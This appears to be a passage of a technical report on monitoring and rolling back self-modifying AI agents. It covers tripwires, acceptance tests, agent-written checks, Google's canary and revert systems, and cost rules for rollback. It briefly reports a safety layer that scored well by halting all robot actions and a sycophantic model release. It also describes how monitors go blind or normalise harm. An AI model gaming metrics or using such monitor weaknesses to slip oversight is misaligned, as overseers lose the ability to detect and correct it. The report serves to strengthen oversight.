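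Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, did this with a simulated two-armed robot that had to insert a peg into a hole. Neural networks controlled the robot, and training updated them in each of 13 rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the updated networks with ones damaged by random noise added to the parameters. Four runs with different random seeds gave twelve planted faults. Because the robot rarely completed the task, the researchers measured its reward, a continuous score that also reflects partial progress.

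One study compared an acceptance test with a tripwire. The acceptance test ran the new and current versions on 30 fresh episodes each, and kept the new version if its reward was no more than 10% lower. The tripwire accepted every new version but restored the previous one if the reward then fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

The acceptance test stopped all twelve faults, which was almost certain in advance because they lowered the reward by 16 to 36%, well above the test's threshold. The test also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, although some of these may really have been worse. The tripwire caught nine of the twelve faults and gave no false alarms. All three misses came from the same run, in which the measured drops were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%.

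Qin and colleagues then added different amounts of noise to the final networks and tested each amount twelve times, three times per seed.

| Noise (standard deviations) | Average drop in reward, range across seeds | Alarms in 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.3% to −0.5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | −3.0% to 4.2% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 |

The first three rows show zeros because a 15% rule is designed not to fire on smaller losses. In the first row, undamaged networks scored up to 10.3% above the baseline, perhaps because they had improved in the last few rounds. This reveals another weakness, since a fault in such a network would have to cancel that gain and then push the score 15% below the baseline before the tripwire fired.

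In the running example, the agent's success rate takes 135 days to fall 15% from a fixed reference of 90%, to 76.5%. If the baseline is instead the median of the last three days, it stays only 0.2 points above the current rate, so the slow decline alone will almost never trigger the rule. The planted faults therefore have to include slow ones, or the operator will test the rule only on the faults it handles best.

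A convincing test also needs many faults. If a tripwire caught twelve out of twelve independent faults, its true miss rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, it would have to catch 59 in a row. Qin and colleagues' evidence is weaker than evidence from twelve independent faults, because the misses clustered in one of only four runs.

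Counting misses alone can also be misleading. Qin and colleagues built a safety layer to screen the robot's actions, and on five of six tasks it removed at least 98% of rule violations. It did this by replacing most or all of the actions with no movement, so the robot never completed a task. The original measure counted violations but not completed tasks, so the layer looked almost perfect. A rule that restored the reference version every day would likewise never miss a fault, but it would also discard good changes. Google's *Canarying Releases* sets the right standard for such tests, which is to catch bad releases and let good ones through.

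### Checks that an agent writes for itself

An agent could also write its own tripwires. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tests how well this works in five settings: two arcade games, a survival game, a simulated online service, and reports compiled from the simulated apps of AppWorld. Agents built on up to seven models wrote programs for these tasks and improved them over several rounds. The researchers also told some agents to write checks on the assumptions behind their programs. The programs then ran without the agents while the researchers changed something in the environment, such as the effect of an action. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance on a task that was still possible.

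The study compared the agents' checks with two outside monitors. A general monitor used 20 ordinary runs to set normal ranges for many recorded statistics, and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. An outcome rule raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half its normal average. The table shows the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An alarm is needless if it follows a change the program could handle.

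| Setting | Failures | Missed: own checks / general monitor / outcome rule | Needless alarms: own checks / general monitor / outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% / 5% / 7% | 23% / 69% / 11% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% / 18% / 9% | 8% / 58% / 0% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% / 0% / 8% | 13% / 52% / 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% / 61% / not possible | 0% / 40% / not possible |
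| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% / 0% / 25% | 32% / 100% / 7% |

The outcome rule raises an alarm when an aggregate metric crosses a threshold, and it gave the best balance in the first three settings. However, it was bound to do well because it is almost the same as the study's definition of a failure. The result supports automatic alarms for losses of half or more, but not for losses of a few points. In AppWorld, the program couldn't check whether its report was correct, so it had no outcome to monitor.

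The agents' own checks often raised no alarm because they no longer applied. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again, so the check never failed even though rescues had fallen to zero. For Seaquest as a whole, comparing how often each check passed and failed with how often it normally did reduced the misses from 52% to 15%. A tripwire should therefore also raise an alarm when its data stop arriving.

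Codex wrote much better checks when its instructions explained their purpose. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph saying that only a failed check would call the agent back. In new programs, the share of failures Codex missed then fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. With the same paragraph, three open models still missed 84 to 100% of failures in AppWorld.

Early alarms were valuable. In replays of ten-day Seaquest runs where the environment changed before day 4, the failing programs achieved 35% of their normal total when nothing called the agent back, 46% with their own checks, and 81% with the general monitor. But these alarms called the agent to repair its program, and a rollback would probably have achieved little, because the program hadn't changed and its older versions came from the same original environment. Before rolling back, an operator should therefore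 check that the reference version does better than the current one on today's tasks, and this check can be automated.

### What a rollback restores

Rollback is simplest when it undoes only the latest change. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small language models and returns to the previous model when the score falls. In one benchmark experiment, 17 new training examples lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system discarded them. A mistaken rollback would have wasted one training step, and no user depended on the new model.

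An agent that has run for weeks has much more to restore. If the operator restores its prompts and code but not its memory, the old version will work with notes that newer versions wrote. *ChronoMem* (2026) avoids this by saving a snapshot of the entire memory at every write. Restoring a snapshot deletes anything useful the agent has learned from users since it was saved, so the operator may want to copy some notes back.

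Some remnants of a rolled-back attempt are harder to find. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of agents that had abandoned an attempt and gone back to an earlier point. The server running the language model still held intermediate results from the abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 cases, these results changed a protected decision, even though the request no longer contained that attempt's text.

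Old software may also be unable to read new data. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes this kind of incompatibility as the most common reason why Amazon's teams couldn't roll back. To avoid it, they change a data format in two releases. The first release can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second, usually deployed a few days later, starts writing the new format. The team can then safely roll back to the first release, which can read both formats, but not to the version before it, which can't read the new one.

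For a self-modifying agent, this means that the reference version can become unusable for rollback without anyone noticing. If the agent changes the format of its notes on day 10, the version from day 0 can't read anything written after that. Somebody has to convert the notes or update the reference version to read them, preferably before an alarm goes off. Amazon's teams also rehearse rollbacks in a test environment. They install the new version on half of the machines, then on all of them, and then roll it back while looking for errors.

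Restoring an agent to an earlier state, even perfectly, doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) presents a method that restores an agent's context and files to an earlier checkpoint, but notes that this can't retract a sent email. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that few systems can reverse outside effects such as payments and deletions. Most don't record which actions relied on a piece of stored information, so an operator who later finds that the information was bad has no list of actions to repair.

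The damage is easier to limit beforehand. Lonkar recommends running a new version on a small share of tasks before adopting it permanently. If a version wrongly sends an email in 1% of tasks, it would send ten such emails a day when run on all 1,000 daily tasks, but only about one every two days when run on 50 of them.

### Pausing, reverting and returning to the reference

An operator can respond to an alarm without undoing every change. Suppose the alarm in the running example comes on day 15, when the agent succeeds on 88.5% of tasks. The table compares four responses over the next 30 days, assuming 1,000 tasks a day. The last two also pause new changes.

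| Response | Success rate after 30 days | Kept changes discarded | Extra failed tasks in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 85.5% | 0 | 915 |
| Pause new changes | 88.5% | 0 | 450 |
| Revert the last five changes | 89.0% | 5 | 300 |
| Return to the reference version | 90.0% | 15 | 0 |

A pause prevents about half of the extra failures without discarding anything or changing the agent's memory. If the alarm is false, the pause only delays improvements until somebody lifts it. Pausing is therefore a good automatic response even when the alarm is quite likely to be false.

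Reverting the last few changes works well after a sudden drop, because a CUSUM alarm comes soon enough that those changes probably include the harmful one. In a steady decline, reverting them recovers only a third of the loss.

A more selective response is to remove only the harmful part of a change. *AutoSaddler* (2026) instructs an agent to find the edit that caused a regression, revert only the harmful lines, and then check for runtime errors. This preserves the most good work, but the agent has to know which lines are harmful, and no practical number of runs can identify them when each of fifty changes lowers the score by 0.1 points. A check for runtime errors also doesn't show whether performance has recovered.

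### Automatic decisions at Google

Automatic rollback has long been used in ordinary software. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. A change first goes to a small part of a service, called the canary. The system compares the canary with unchanged parts of the service for at least five minutes and returns a pass or a fail. The release tool can then continue, roll back or alert a person. Automatic action suits this setting because only one change is being tested and the old version is still running alongside it.

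The system works best with a few metrics that are stable when a service is healthy and change drastically when it isn't, but Davidovič and Beyer found that such metrics are surprisingly rare. The system also learns what is normal for each service. If a team keeps retrying a harmful release, the system eventually treats the harm as normal and stops flagging it, as a monitor with a moving baseline would. Davidovič and Beyer say the system probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

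Undoing changes that have already joined a shared codebase is harder, because the software must first identify which one caused the problem. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy et al., 2024) studied this at Google. The Bayesian search algorithm described earlier was right for 99.54% of tests, but only 77.37% of the changes it flagged were at fault.

The two figures differ because a harmful change often breaks many tests. Suppose the algorithm gives 10,000 verdicts, of which 9,954 correctly blame 157 harmful changes and 46 each blame a different innocent one. Then 99.54% of its verdicts are correct, but 46 of the 203 blamed changes, or 23%, are innocent. Reverting every blamed change would have meant about 20 to 130 wrong reverts a day. Each wrong revert leaves a developer trying to explain a failure that their change didn't cause. Earlier systems made so many mistakes that developers of core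 libraries opted out of automatic reverts.

Google's existing rule was to revert a change only if it appeared to have broken at least ten tests. In a two-week evaluation on past data, this rule would have reverted 26.3% of the harmful changes, and 1.5% of its reverts would have been wrong. SafeRevert also uses other evidence, such as how often the tests fail by chance and how large the change is. It would have reverted 55.7% of the harmful changes, leaving the rest for people to handle, and 0.5% of its reverts would have been wrong.

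An agent's operator can divide the work the same way, acting automatically when the evidence is strong and leaving other cases to people. But Google's accuracy figures don't apply to agents, because most of its broken tests fail every time, while an agent's changes may lower the aggregate metric by only a fraction of a point.

### When a rollback is worthwhile

An operator should roll back when the expected loss avoided exceeds the expected value of the discarded improvements plus the cost of the rollback. Let p be the probability that the kept changes have made the agent worse. If they have, the rollback avoids a loss L. If they haven't, it discards improvements worth G. It costs C either way. The rule is then

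p × L > (1 − p) × G + C

G counts only when the alarm is false, because a net decline already includes the benefit of any good changes.

In the running example, suppose new changes are paused and nobody would otherwise repair the agent for 30 days. A real loss of 1.5 points causes 15 failed tasks a day, so L is 450 failed tasks. If the alarm is false, suppose the kept changes have raised the success rate by 0.5 points, so G is 150 failed tasks avoided. Restoring and checking the old version takes an engineer one working day, which is equivalent to about 100 failed tasks at the five minutes per task given earlier.

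With the earlier base rates, the share of alarms that were real (p) was about 82% for a single metric and about 9% for 50 metrics at the same threshold.

| Probability that the alarm is real | Expected loss avoided | Expected improvements discarded | Cost of rollback | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 369 | 27 | 100 | Roll back |
| 9% | 41 | 137 | 100 | Keep the current version |

The two sides are equal when the probability that the loss is real is about 42%. A confirmation test can move the probability across this threshold. With 4,000 fresh tasks for each version, the test described earlier confirms a typical real loss 94% of the time and a false alarm 2.5% of the time. Confirmation is therefore about 38 times as likely if the loss is real, which raises a probability of 9% to 79%. The pause, confirmation and rollback could all run without a person.

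The result is only as accurate as the estimate of L. In the sycophancy case, an operator who measured loss by user ratings would have estimated L at zero or below, and no amount of confirmation on the same metric would have justified a rollback.

### Speed and human review

The rule above compares a rollback with doing nothing for a month, but often the alternative is to let a person look first. Suppose the review takes one day and always gives the right answer. If the alarm is real, an immediate rollback saves one day of losses. If it is false, the rollback wastes its own cost and one day of the discarded improvements. In the running example, acting immediately is better only if

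p × 15 > (1 − p) × (100 + 5)

which requires p to be above 87.5%. Even at 82%, the operator should wait for the review, because a slow decline does little damage in a day.

The probability above which an immediate rollback is better than waiting for a review depends on the circumstances. If the review takes a week, the threshold is 56%. If it takes one day but users bring 100,000 tasks a day, the threshold is 29%. With 1,000 tasks a day and a sudden fall of 20 points, it is 34%. A fall that large is almost certainly real, but it may have an external cause, so the comparison with the reference version is still necessary.

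Fast action is also more valuable when harm spreads. AWS advises customers to consider rolling back other environments that might be affected, even if users there haven't noticed a problem yet. But human review is more useful when a rollback would discard weeks of changes, when data formats have changed, or when the agent has sent messages or payments that somebody must correct.

Human review can also fail. OpenAI's managers knew about the testers' doubts and released the model anyway, and Davidovič and Beyer describe teams that ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Reviewers can also be slow to see a pattern, as in the Claude Code case, where complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. A person should therefore be able to order a rollback even when the metrics look good, but should have to give a written reason for overriding a confirmed alarm.

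An automatic rollback limits the damage when nobody is available, but it doesn't correct the process that produced the harmful changes. If the agent in the running example resumes its work after each rollback, its success rate will fall about 1.5 points in 15 days, return to 90%, and start falling again. The rate will average about 89.2%, which is better than an endless decline, but the agent will never make lasting progress. It may also repeat the same mistakes if the rollback erases its record of them. The operator should store that record outside the restored state and require a person's approval before the agent resumes making changes after an automatic rollback.
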